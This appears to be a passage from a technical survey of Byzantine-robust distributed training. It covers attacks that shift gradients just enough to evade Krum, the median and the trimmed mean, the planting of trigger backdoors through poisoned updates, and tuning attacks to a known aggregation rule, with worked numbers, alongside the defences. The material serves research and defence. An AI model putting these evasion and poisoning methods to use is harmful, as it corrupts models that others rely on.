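An attacker can shift updates further without being detected when honest workers disagree more. When Baruch and colleagues shifted all the workers' updates by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 89% on MNIST. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. Workers training on MNIST's simple digits soon agree on the direction, so a standard deviation is a smaller distance than it is for workers training on CIFAR-10's photographs, who keep disagreeing.

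### Planting a backdoor

The same leeway also lets corrupted workers plant a backdoor, which is more useful to an attacker than ruining the model. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. The corrupted workers train a copy of the model to give the wrong answer on those inputs, with a penalty for moving any parameter far from μⱼ. They then clip every parameter to within z spreads of μⱼ before sending the copy.

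Baruch and colleagues used a bright 5 × 5 square in the corner of an image as the trigger, with 12 of 51 workers corrupted and z only 0.2. On MNIST, the models trained with Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean gave the attacker's answer for at least 99.9% of images with the square, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with each of these rules, and accuracy fell by four to eight points. An owner training a model for a new task would have no reason to find that drop suspicious. The backdoor was again less effective against the mean, but with a larger z and more weight on the backdoor, the model trained with the mean gave the attacker's answer every time on MNIST.

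### Turning the gradient around

The other attack of 2019 came from *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), by the three researchers who had proposed Zeno. The paper argued that most guarantees limit the wrong quantity, the distance between the server's result F and the true gradient g. Training instead needs F and g to point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product ⟨g, F⟩ is positive. If it is negative, a small step raises the loss.

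Limiting the distance between the rule's output F and the gradient g ensures that F points in the right direction only when g is longer than the limit. Suppose F is never more than 1 away from g. If g has length 0.5, F can equal −g, which is exactly 1 away from g and points in the opposite direction.

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. In order, the five values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. This is an honest worker's value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, so it satisfies the median's guarantee. But it has the wrong sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

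The same thing happens in every coordinate when Byzantine workers are the largest possible minority, with n = 2f + 1. They place all their values on the far side of zero, beyond every honest value, and the median becomes the honest value nearest to them. If the true gradient entry gⱼ is positive, that is the lowest honest value. Its average is at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below gⱼ, whatever the distribution of the noise, so the median is negative on average if

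|gⱼ| < σ/√(n − f − 1).

When this holds for every coordinate, the result points backwards on average. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.29σ in the worst case for the attacker. For normally distributed noise, the lowest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack reverses any gradient entry smaller than 1.67σ.

Training brings this condition about and makes the attack easier as the model improves, because g shrinks near a minimum while the sampling noise does not. Bernstein and colleagues found that every entry of the gradient they measured eventually fell below 1.15 times its noise, which is under the 1.67σ that this attack can reverse.

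The attack weakens quickly with fewer Byzantine workers. With five out of 25, the median moves by only about 0.3σ, so only entries smaller than that change sign. Özfatura and colleagues consider it one of the attack's main drawbacks that it needs a large share of corrupted workers.

### Large vectors for the median, small ones for Krum

In experiments, Xie and colleagues had each Byzantine worker send −ε times the mean of the honest gradients. The best ε for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule.

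Against the median, a large ε works better for the attacker. In the example above, ε = 0.1 would make both Byzantine values, and so the median, −0.01. That has the wrong sign but is only a tenth of the size of the median that −4 and −2 produced. Once the Byzantine values lie beyond all the honest ones, enlarging them further makes no difference, because the median doesn't depend on how far away they are.

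Krum rejects Byzantine values that are far from the honest ones, but it can select identical Byzantine values placed close to them. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. With nine workers and f = 3, a value's score is the sum of its squared distances to the four nearest other values, and Krum returns the value with the lowest score. The four values nearest to a Byzantine value are the other two Byzantine values, 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304, for the value 0. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22. If the three workers had sent −4 instead, their scores would have been about 32, and Krum would have returned 0.14.

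Xie and colleagues tested Krum with 11 Byzantine workers out of 25. By the same reasoning as for MultiKrum, Krum selects one of the copies in high dimensions if (1 + ε)·‖g‖ is less than about 3.3 times the length of an honest worker's error. With ε = 0.1, the gradient can be up to about three times as long as the error. With ε = 10, it has to be less than a third as long.

They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and started the attack after it had made some progress. Krum failed for small values of ε and even for ε = 1, where the vectors are as long as the honest mean, but it withstood ε = 10. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed whenever ε was positive, and training stalled at ε = 0. The median still worked at ε = −10, which enlarges the gradient in the correct direction.

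The experiments support the attack on Krum better than the theorem does. The theorem requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, that is, more than 20 for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1, but the test had 14. Xie and colleagues note that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Earlier tests missed the problem because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues sent Krum reversed gradients, but very long ones, which Krum handles best. Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels, which probably put wrong values on both sides of the honest ones, where they largely balanced. An effective attack on the median has to put all the wrong values on one side.

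Later experiments often use the two attacks as a pair. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both as an estimated gradient g plus a multiple of an attack vector. The small shift subtracts one standard deviation in each coordinate. The reversal subtracts 1.1g, so the Byzantine workers send −0.1g.

### Small errors that agree

Crafted errors can do more damage than random errors of the same size because they all point the same way. Suppose ten of 51 workers have a fault that adds random noise with a spread of σ to every coordinate. Each worker's extra error has length √d·σ, the same as a crafted shift with z = 1. In the server's mean, the ten random errors partly cancel and leave about 0.06σ per coordinate, while ten crafted errors leave 0.2σ.

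Over 1,000 rounds, the random errors typically add up to about 2σ in each coordinate and the crafted ones to 196σ, before multiplying by the learning rate. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* calls both 2019 attacks "time-coupled" because each round's bias is hard to detect but accumulates. Özfatura and colleagues measured how similar the errors were from round to round under a rule that limits how far each message may lie from the previous round's result. The errors that remained in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Some defences therefore use information from past rounds.

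The rules tested in 2019 process each round separately, and a median or trimmed mean also processes each coordinate separately. A value one standard deviation from the mean doesn't stand out in any one coordinate, since about a third of honest values are further out. Krum combines the coordinates, but only into a distance, and honest vectors are just as distant as the attacker's. A random failure passes these checks only if it happens to be small, and then it usually does little harm. An attacker passes them with an error that is small in each coordinate but large in total.

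An attacker can shift each coordinate only slightly and still make a total change larger than the gradient itself. Altenbernd and colleagues found gradients with a length of about 2 in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a model with a billion parameters, a shift of 0.0001 in every coordinate has a length of 3.2.

Such a shift does not have to oppose the gradient. In *A Little Is Enough*, the attacker pushes every parameter upwards, whichever way the gradient points. The model may therefore still improve early in training, but the push continues when the gradient shrinks. If the server's gradient is always the true gradient g plus a fixed shift, training settles where g equals minus the shift instead of where g is zero. With Krum and z = 1, g at that point is still as large as a typical worker's sampling error.

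The shift is hidden only from rules that check single coordinates or total distances. A server could instead divide each entry's deviation from the mean by that coordinate's spread and average the results over a million coordinates. If the noise in different coordinates were independent, an honest vector would score within a few thousandths of zero, and a vector shifted by one spread in every coordinate would score 1. Real gradient entries are correlated, which makes the two vectors harder to tell apart. The attacker can also choose which coordinates to shift up and which to shift down, so the server wouldn't know which average to take. Liu, Huang and colleagues write in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (AAAI 2026) that most existing robust methods still suffer from this "curse of dimensionality".

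## How much does an attacker gain by knowing the aggregation rule?

The two attacks of 2019 use the same formula against every aggregation rule, and the attacker only has to set one number, the shift z or the factor ε. An attacker who knows the server's rule can do more damage by running the rule on its own machine, trying different messages and sending the most harmful ones. The rule may not be hard to find out, since a service provider may publish it for transparency.

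### Pushing the result the wrong way

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem that the attacker solves again in every round. Let F₀ be the server's result if every worker were honest, and F′ its result after the attack. The attacker chooses its f messages to maximise

⟨sign(F₀), F₀ − F′⟩,

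where sign(F₀) replaces each entry of F₀ with +1 or −1. If an entry is 0.3 and the attack lowers it to −0.1, that entry adds 0.4 to the total. If the attack raises it to 0.5, the total falls by 0.2.

The direction of the changes matters a great deal for some rules. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the total size of the changes, regardless of direction. With 20 of 100 workers corrupted, this raised Krum's error rate on the MNIST digits from 14% to 87%, but the trimmed mean's error rate was 10%, compared with 12% without an attack. Maximising the formula above raised the trimmed mean's error rate to 52%. An attack that ignores direction will often push a parameter further the way it was already going.

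In the best attack on the trimmed mean, all f corrupted workers send values below the lowest honest one wherever an entry of F₀ is positive. A trimmed mean with b = f then discards those f values and the f highest honest ones, and averages the rest. With 20 of 100 workers corrupted and normally distributed noise, this moves each entry by about 0.42σ. More extreme values would have no further effect, so the attacker stays fairly close to the honest range to avoid notice.

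Krum is harder to optimise against because its result jumps from one worker's vector to another's. Fang and colleagues therefore consider only messages whose entries all have size λ and signs opposite to those of F₀. They start with a large λ and halve it until Krum selects the message. The other corrupted workers support it by sending almost the same vector, but not exact copies because a server could easily spot those.

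This version of the attack requires the attacker to see the honest gradients. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only what its own 20 workers would have sent if they were honest, and uses that to estimate the signs and the honest range. The table gives error rates for logistic regression on MNIST and for a neural network on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from cancer patients.

| Data and rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
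| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| MNIST, median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Seeing the honest gradients adds little to an attack on Krum, but it more than doubles the trimmed mean's error on MNIST. The difference for the trimmed mean may come mainly from wrongly estimated signs. When Fang and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean while training a neural network on MNIST, the attacker with partial knowledge got 76% of the signs right. The other 24% of its pushes helped the model, so the net push was about half as strong as with full knowledge. The error rate also rose by about half as much, 8 percentage points instead of 17, though error rates need not scale with the net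 push.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues then tested attacks designed for one rule against a server using another. The attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14%, while the attack designed for Krum raised it to 70%. With partial knowledge, the trimmed-mean attack sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. This puts the whole vector at least three times as far from the mean as a typical honest one, so Krum rejects it. The Krum attack raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, while the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised it to 25%.

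These results suggest that keeping the rule secret could protect a server against an attacker that guesses a single rule and relies on it. The test did not include an attacker that looks for messages many rules accept.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed attacks for when the attacker knows the aggregation rule and for when it doesn't. Every corrupted worker sends m + λp, where m is the mean of the honest gradients the attacker knows, p is a fixed harmful direction and λ is the size of the push. The attacker searches for the best λ.

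An attacker that knows the rule looks for the largest λ at which Krum selects its vector, or at which MultiKrum accepts all f of its vectors. For the median and the trimmed mean, it picks the λ that moves the result furthest from m.

If the attacker does not know the rule, it stays close enough to the honest gradients v₁, v₂, … that a filter based on distance is unlikely to reject its vector v. The two versions differ in how they define "close enough":

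- Min-Max requires the largest distance from v to any honest gradient to be no more than the largest distance between two honest gradients: maxᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖.
- Min-Sum requires the sum of squared distances from v to the honest gradients to be no more than the highest such sum for an honest gradient: Σᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

Suppose 40 honest workers have independent errors of equal length in a model with many parameters. The Min-Max and Min-Sum limits then both allow a push about as long as one honest worker's error, or roughly one standard deviation per coordinate. With ten corrupted workers, the earlier MultiKrum calculation gives a limit of about 1.27 standard deviations, so an attacker who knows the rule can push about a quarter further. Real gradients vary in length, which loosens the Min-Max limit more than the Min-Sum limit.

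The main tests used the CIFAR-10 photographs, divided evenly among 50 workers, ten of which were corrupted. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost. For attackers who don't know the rule, it gives the larger of the losses caused by Min-Max and Min-Sum. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) discards gradients that point in an unusual direction.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attacker knows rule and honest gradients | Knows honest gradients only | Knows rule only | Knows neither |
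| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 30.1 | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 30.8 | 35.3 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 44.5 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 47.0 | 31.5 | 46.8 | 22.2 |

For an attacker who sees the honest gradients, knowing the rule adds about 14 points of damage against Krum and 16 against AFA, but only one to six against the other rules. Keeping the rule secret therefore helps much less than the test with wrong guesses suggested. Differences of a few points mean little, because each figure is an average of three runs, and Min-Max did 3.9 points more damage to MultiKrum without the honest gradients than with them, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance.

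The attack tailored to Bulyan did less damage than Min-Sum when the attacker could not see the honest gradients. Knowing the rule can't be a handicap, though, because an attacker who knows it can still use Min-Sum.

Seeing the honest gradients helps an attacker more when workers have different data. In FEMNIST, where each worker holds one person's handwriting, the attack tailored to Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker saw the honest gradients and by 2.9 when it did not, presumably because a few people's handwriting is not enough to estimate the other workers' gradients well.

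Knowing the rule helps the attacker partly by letting it choose a better direction p. On MNIST, pushing Krum straight against the mean gradient raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing every entry by the same amount against its sign lowered it by 24.1. An attacker who knows the rule can find the better direction beforehand by simulating a small training run on its own data. Without knowing the rule, it has to choose a direction that works against most rules. On CIFAR-10, the direction that worked best against the other rules was not the best one against Krum, which probably explains some of Krum's 14-point difference.

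An attacker gains most from knowing the rule when the rule has a particular flaw. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence that computes the server's result with and without each gradient, then discards the gradients that do the most harm on a few test examples. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked it with enormous vectors. The trimmed mean inside the defence removes these vectors anyway, so leaving one out changes almost nothing, and the test can't distinguish it from an honest gradient. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy by 84.2 points, compared with 23.4 for the Min-Max attack, which never sends vectors that large. However, in the original description the server combines the remaining gradients with a robust rule, which should remove such vectors. The version they attacked probably just averages the remaining gradients.

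### Searching a short list in every round

An attacker who knows the rule can tune an attack with a simple search. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* tunes the A Little Is Enough attack by trying shifts of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the honest spread. In each round, the attacker runs the server's rule once for each multiplier and uses the one that moves the result furthest from the honest mean. In the tests, four of the 17 workers were Byzantine.

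Here is the same search for a model with one parameter. Five honest workers send 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, which have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Two Byzantine workers each send 1.0 plus 0.4 times the multiplier. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values, and Krum allows for two Byzantine workers.

| Multiplier | Value sent by both | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
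| −2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.27 | 1.6 |

Against the trimmed mean, the attacker picks −2, which lowers the result by 0.3. No other pair of values could shift it further. Against Krum, the attacker picks +2. Krum then selects the honest value 1.6 rather than 1.8, because the two Byzantine values are close to 1.6 and give it the best score. The result is 0.6 too high.

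A result of 1.6 still has the right sign, though, so the model moves in the right direction but too far. The search measures only distance, so it has the same weakness as the undirected attack that Fang and colleagues tried. It also starts over each round, so it may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue that earlier attacks fell short because the corrupted workers' updates were consistent only within a round. Their attack keeps the malicious updates consistent across rounds.

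### Exploiting a server without memory

An attacker may be able to do lasting damage knowing only that the server aggregates each round without using earlier ones. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their limit on such methods, mentioned earlier, for any algorithm whose output stays the same when the workers' names are reshuffled in every round.

To see why this is a weakness, suppose a model has one parameter x and the server has 1,000 workers. In one situation, all the workers are honest. Each sends the gradient x with probability 96% and x − 5 with probability 4%, because of an unusual sample. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2.

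In the other situation, 920 honest workers always send x, so the best value is 0. The other 80 are Byzantine. In each round, about 40 of them send x − 5 and the rest send x. The exact number sending x − 5 varies randomly, as it would in the all-honest case.

In both cases, the server receives practically the same collection of numbers. Without memory it must treat the two cases alike, so it ends up at least 0.1 from the best value in one of them, however long it trains. Ignoring the unusual values fails when they come from honest workers, and using them lets attackers move the model 0.2 away from the best value. A server that kept records would soon detect that every unusual value came from the same 80 workers.

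A given bias causes a larger error when the loss is flatter. If the honest gradient were 0.1x instead of x, the same bias would move the final value by 2 instead of 0.2, because the gradient opposing it would be only a tenth as large at each x.

The theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds, which is about 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds if the logarithm is natural. The damage also appears in smaller groups. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the A Little Is Enough attack significantly lowered accuracy under every robust rule they tested without memory.

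*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* relates this error to the robustness coefficient κ, which limits how far a rule's output can be from the honest mean. When the workers have similar data, the lasting error can be on the order of κσ²/μ, where μ is the curvature of the loss. This can be far more than the earlier limit of (f/n)σ²/μ, since κ is often much larger than f/n. However, the proof uses an artificial rule that always errs in the same direction, by as much as κ allows, so it doesn't show that Krum or the median would have as large an error.

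The usual remedy is momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its gradients. But an attacker who knows that the server relies on this history can adapt to that too. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that history becomes unreliable when the set of Byzantine workers changes, because a worker's earlier misbehaviour can still affect its messages after it becomes honest. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops attackers from posing as someone else but not from taking over new machines.

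### Copying an honest worker

When honest workers have different data, an attacker can do harm without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, all Byzantine workers choose the same honest worker and copy its message in every round. No filter can reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the honest worker's message.

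Suppose ten honest workers send +1 and ten send −1, so their mean is 0. Five Byzantine workers copy an honest worker that sends +1, so 15 workers now send +1 and 10 send −1. The median and Krum's choice are both +1, while the plain mean moves only to 0.2. If the two honest groups hold different kinds of images, a server using the median learns from one kind and ignores the other.

The paper tested the attack with five of 25 workers Byzantine, on balanced data that the researchers divided either at random or unevenly.

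| Rule | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with different data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |

Centred clipping, another rule, limits how far any one message can pull the result, and it still reached 91.5% when workers had different data. The three rules that did badly all depend on there being a typical vector, and there is none when every worker's data are different. They can fail even without an attacker. On an MNIST set with many more examples of some digits than others, again divided unevenly, the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4% with no Byzantine workers, compared with 98.8% for the mean. The mimic attack creates a similar imbalance in balanced data.

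### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

Researchers usually test a defence against a handful of known attacks. The worst result is only a lower bound on the harm an informed attacker could do, because the best attack may not be among those tested. For example, when Fang and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on MNIST, flipped labels raised its error rate from 12% to 13%, but another attack raised it to 52%.

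Testing against a fixed list of attacks can even rank defences in the wrong order. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, AFA lost at most 7.0 points to the two older attacks (Fang and colleagues' attack and A Little Is Enough) when the attacker saw the honest gradients. The other five rules in the table above each lost more than 20 points to at least one of them, so AFA looked by far the safest. Against attacks tailored to each rule, AFA lost 47.0 points, the most of the six.

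An attack's name is also a poor guide to how hard a test is. Bolatov and colleagues test every rule against A Little Is Enough with z = 1, although the most harmful shift differs from rule to rule. In their "mimic" attack, workers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the mean of the honest gradients, rather than copying another worker. This reversed gradient is much easier to tell from an honest message than a copy is.

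In systems without a central server, the list should also cover which machines the attacker takes over. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) studies networks in which each machine averages models with its neighbours. The same number of Byzantine machines can do much more harm in well-connected positions, so a defence may look strong only because the test placed them in less connected ones.

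Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and compare defences by their worst result over several attacks. Using the worst result is stricter than averaging, but it still depends on which attacks are tested. Their rule gives less weight to suspiciously similar messages. An attacker who knew this could spread its messages out, so a demanding test would include such an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tailored an attack to their own defence, and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of shopping records it did more damage than any other attack they tried.

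## Does protection against attackers also cover random failures?

A defence proved safe against every possible attack also covers any random failure that fits the model behind the proof, because an attacker could choose to send whatever a broken chip would send. That model usually allows at most f of the n vectors to be wrong in any round and assumes that the server combines them without error. Random failures can break either condition, and the proof then no longer applies.

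### One wrong number in a million

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each number that a worker sends has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving wrong, independently of the rest. A whole gradient then arrives intact with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. With 20 workers, about seven gradients are intact on average, and more than half are intact in only 7% of rounds. Krum needs at least 12 intact gradients out of 20, which happens in 3% of rounds.

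But only about 20 of the 20 million numbers are wrong, and two workers have an error in the same coordinate in only about one round in 5,300. In almost every round, the median of each coordinate is therefore taken over at least 19 correct values out of 20.

This error rate is far higher than anyone has measured across a whole cluster, and real hardware errors are not spread evenly across machines. Ma and colleagues tested 15 faulty machines. On five of them, more than one in a million of the intermediate values in the attention computation (not gradient entries) were wrong, and on the worst machine about 3% were. The healthy machines made no errors. Hardware faults in workers therefore mostly corrupt the messages of a few machines, which is the case the usual guarantee covers. Errors scattered across every worker's messages are more likely to come from shared equipment, such as the server's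 network interface.

Statisticians had already studied scattered errors in data tables. Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, calculated that if 1% of values are wrong at random, a table with 69 columns has fewer than half its rows clean. They also proved that such errors defeat a large class of robust estimators whose results change in step with the data when the axes are stretched, rotated or mixed. The breakdown point of such an estimator is one half with a single column, but at most about 7% with ten columns and 1% with 100. For a million columns, their formula gives a limit of about 0.7 wrong values per million, slightly below the rate in the example above.

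In one simulation by Alqallaf and colleagues, with 15 columns and 15% of the values wrong, three estimators of this kind broke down while the coordinate-wise median barely changed. But the researchers warn that coordinate-wise methods are weak against outliers that stand out only when several columns are considered together. They conclude that no estimator can have every kind of robustness in high dimensions.

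### Why Krum cannot be safe against scattered errors

Krum is not in that class, because stretching one axis can change which vector it selects. The proof that Krum fails uses the generalised Byzantine model of Xie and colleagues, which allows up to f wrong cells in each column of the gradient table, in any workers' rows. The classic model is the special case in which all the wrong cells lie in the same f rows.

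Suppose five workers should all send the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but an error changes the first worker's first entry to −1000, the second worker's second entry to −1000, and so on. Every worker's vector now has one wrong entry. Krum returns one of these five vectors, and the inner product of each with the true gradient is 4 − 1000 = −996, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The coordinate-wise median is still (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), because only one of the five values for each coordinate is wrong.

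Xie and colleagues place the errors the same way in their general proof, corrupting entry i of vector i. Every vector then contains a wrong value, which can be arbitrarily large, so the proof applies to every rule that returns one of the vectors it received, provided there are at least as many parameters as workers.

Averaging several rows, as MultiKrum does, only divides the −1000 by the number of rows. The geometric median does no better in this example because the five vectors are all equally far apart. None of them is an outlier, so the geometric median equals the mean, which is −199.2 in every coordinate.

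Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee for the coordinate-wise median that covers both scattered errors and wrong workers. It requires that fewer than half the values in each column be wrong and that the true gradient be longer than √(n − f) · √d · σ. For 20 workers and f = 6, the factor √(n − f) is about 3.7. The corresponding factor in Krum's guarantee, which covers only wrong workers, is 14.4.

If f workers are wrong, each column of the table has at most f wrong values, so a guarantee that covers f wrong values per column also covers f wrong workers. A guarantee that covers only f wrong workers extends to errors scattered across the table if there are at most f of them in total, because each may fall in a different worker's vector. For Krum with 20 workers and a million parameters, that limit is eight wrong numbers out of 20 million.

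*On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2020) formalises this comparison and shows that the per-column model is much harder if an attacker chooses the cells. For normally distributed data, an attacker who corrupts a fraction a of the rows can force an error on the order of a, measured in units of the data's spread. An attacker who corrupts the same fraction of each column, choosing different rows for each, can force an error of at least the order of a√d, where d is the number of columns. When d is a million, the second attacker can force an error at least about 1,000 times as large, ignoring constant factors. Random errors are very unlikely to fall in such a harmful arrangement.

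### Four tests, two opposite results

Xie and colleagues compared seven rules in four tests with 20 workers, and later repeated the tests in *Phocas* with two more rules. They trained a small network on MNIST for 500 rounds and averaged ten runs. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The Gaussian noise test described earlier and an "omniscient" attack corrupted whole vectors. In the omniscient attack, six vectors equal −10²⁰ times the sum of the correct gradients. The bit mask and the gambler attack corrupted scattered numbers.

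| Rule | Gaussian | Omniscient | Bit mask | Gambler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Medoid | learns | fails | fails | fails |
| Geometric median | learns | fails | fails | fails |
| Krum | learns | learns slowly | fails | fails |
| MultiKrum | learns | learns | fails | fails |
| Coordinate-wise median | learns | fails | learns | learns |
| Trimmed mean | learns | fails | learns | learns |
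| Mean around median | learns | learns | learns | learns |
| Phocas | learns | learns | learns | learns |

Krum passed the omniscient test and failed the bit mask, while the coordinate-wise median did the reverse. Neither result would have predicted the other.

Krum handles the omniscient test easily because six vectors of that length are very far from all the others. Their length doesn't affect the median, but all six values in a column lie on the same side, opposite to the sum of the honest values. The median of all 20 is then halfway between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest values, counted from that side. For normally distributed noise, this moves the median by about 0.56σ, enough to reverse the sign of any gradient entry smaller than that. In the Gaussian test, the wrong values fall on both sides, so their effects on the median partly cancel.

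Under the bit mask, the median has 19 good values in each affected column. Krum probably has no clean vector to choose from, since 1,000 errors spread over 20 workers come to about 50 each. Xie and colleagues tried different settings of f for Krum and MultiKrum, but none helped.

The two rules that passed every test average the values near a robust centre. The mean around median averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each column. With the correct f in the omniscient test, it discards the six enormous values and returns exactly the mean of the honest workers' values. Phocas does the same around the trimmed mean.

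Both rules depend on a good estimate of f. When Xie and colleagues set f = 2 in the gambler test, the mean around median crashed. It then discarded only two values per column, so three errors in one column could let an enormous value through. The affected server, one of 20, handles 5,900 of the network's roughly 118,000 parameters. At an error rate of 0.05%, three or more errors should occur in the same column about 0.4 times per 500-round run, which would explain the crash.

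A rule can pass all four tests and still be vulnerable to crafted attacks. The wrong values in these tests are usually huge, while A Little Is Enough, published a year later, uses small ones. On CIFAR-10, its attack defeated a trimmed mean that is closely related to the mean around median.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless recommended the plain coordinate-wise median for most applications, arguing that its worst case, the omniscient attack, "is hard to implement in reality". That argument is reasonable for hardware faults but was too optimistic for attackers. Corrupted workers need only the sign of each gradient entry to push the median to one side, and they can often estimate it from their own data.

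### Faults that move between workers

An intermittent fault may affect one worker today and another tomorrow. Researchers in distributed computing call such faults mobile. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) describes models with a fixed limit on how many machines can be faulty at any time, but in which the set of faulty machines can change between rounds.

A rule that treats each round separately is unaffected by changes in which machines are faulty. Chen and colleagues already allowed a different set of faulty machines in every round, as long as the number faulty at once stayed slightly below half. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) tolerates up to a quarter, provided the attacker does not choose the machines after seeing that round's gradients. The proof requires the remaining honest gradients to be independent samples, and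 choosing machines that way would break their independence. Random hardware faults meet this condition automatically.

Defences that use history, such as momentum, are more vulnerable because they assume that the faulty workers stay the same. Suppose each worker's running average keeps 99% of its old value each round and adds 1% of the new gradient, and the correct value of one gradient entry is always 1. If a fault changes that entry to −1000 for a single round, the average falls to about −9 and stays negative for about 230 rounds, even though the worker is computing correctly again.

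Now suppose that one such fault occurs every 20 rounds, affecting each of the 20 workers in turn. At most one worker is faulty in any round, so a median of the plain gradients would always be right. But 11 or 12 of the running averages used to defend against attackers are negative at any time, so their median is negative too, and the model moves the wrong way.

Faults this large and this frequent would be very unusual, and a simple limit on the size of each gradient entry would stop them before they reached the average. An infinite value is worse because 99% of infinity is still infinity, so the affected worker's average stays infinite until someone resets it.

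*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* tested what happens when the set of Byzantine workers changes during training. Eight of 17 workers reversed their gradients while training on MNIST, and the researchers drew a new random set of eight at fixed intervals. The server combined the workers' updates with the trimmed mean. Momentum with a factor of 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, whereas a factor of 0.9 still worked well with changes every 20 rounds. This fits the number of past rounds that momentum averages over, which is roughly 100 for a factor of 0.99 and 10 for 0.9.

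A shorter memory is safer when faults move between machines, but it gives less protection against small, persistent errors. If the faulty set can change in every round, memory of past rounds does not remove the lasting error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for rules without memory. But an attack designed for momentum needs to switch machines in only about √T of T rounds, or on the order of 100 in 10,000.

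The method proposed in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, DynaBRO, gets most of the benefit of a long average from computations within one round:

1. The server draws a random number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker averages its gradients over 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J samples, and sends all three averages.
3. The server applies a robust rule separately to each group, giving the results a, b and c.
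4. It updates the model with a + 2^J · (c − b), unless J is too large or b and c differ suspiciously, in which case it uses a alone.

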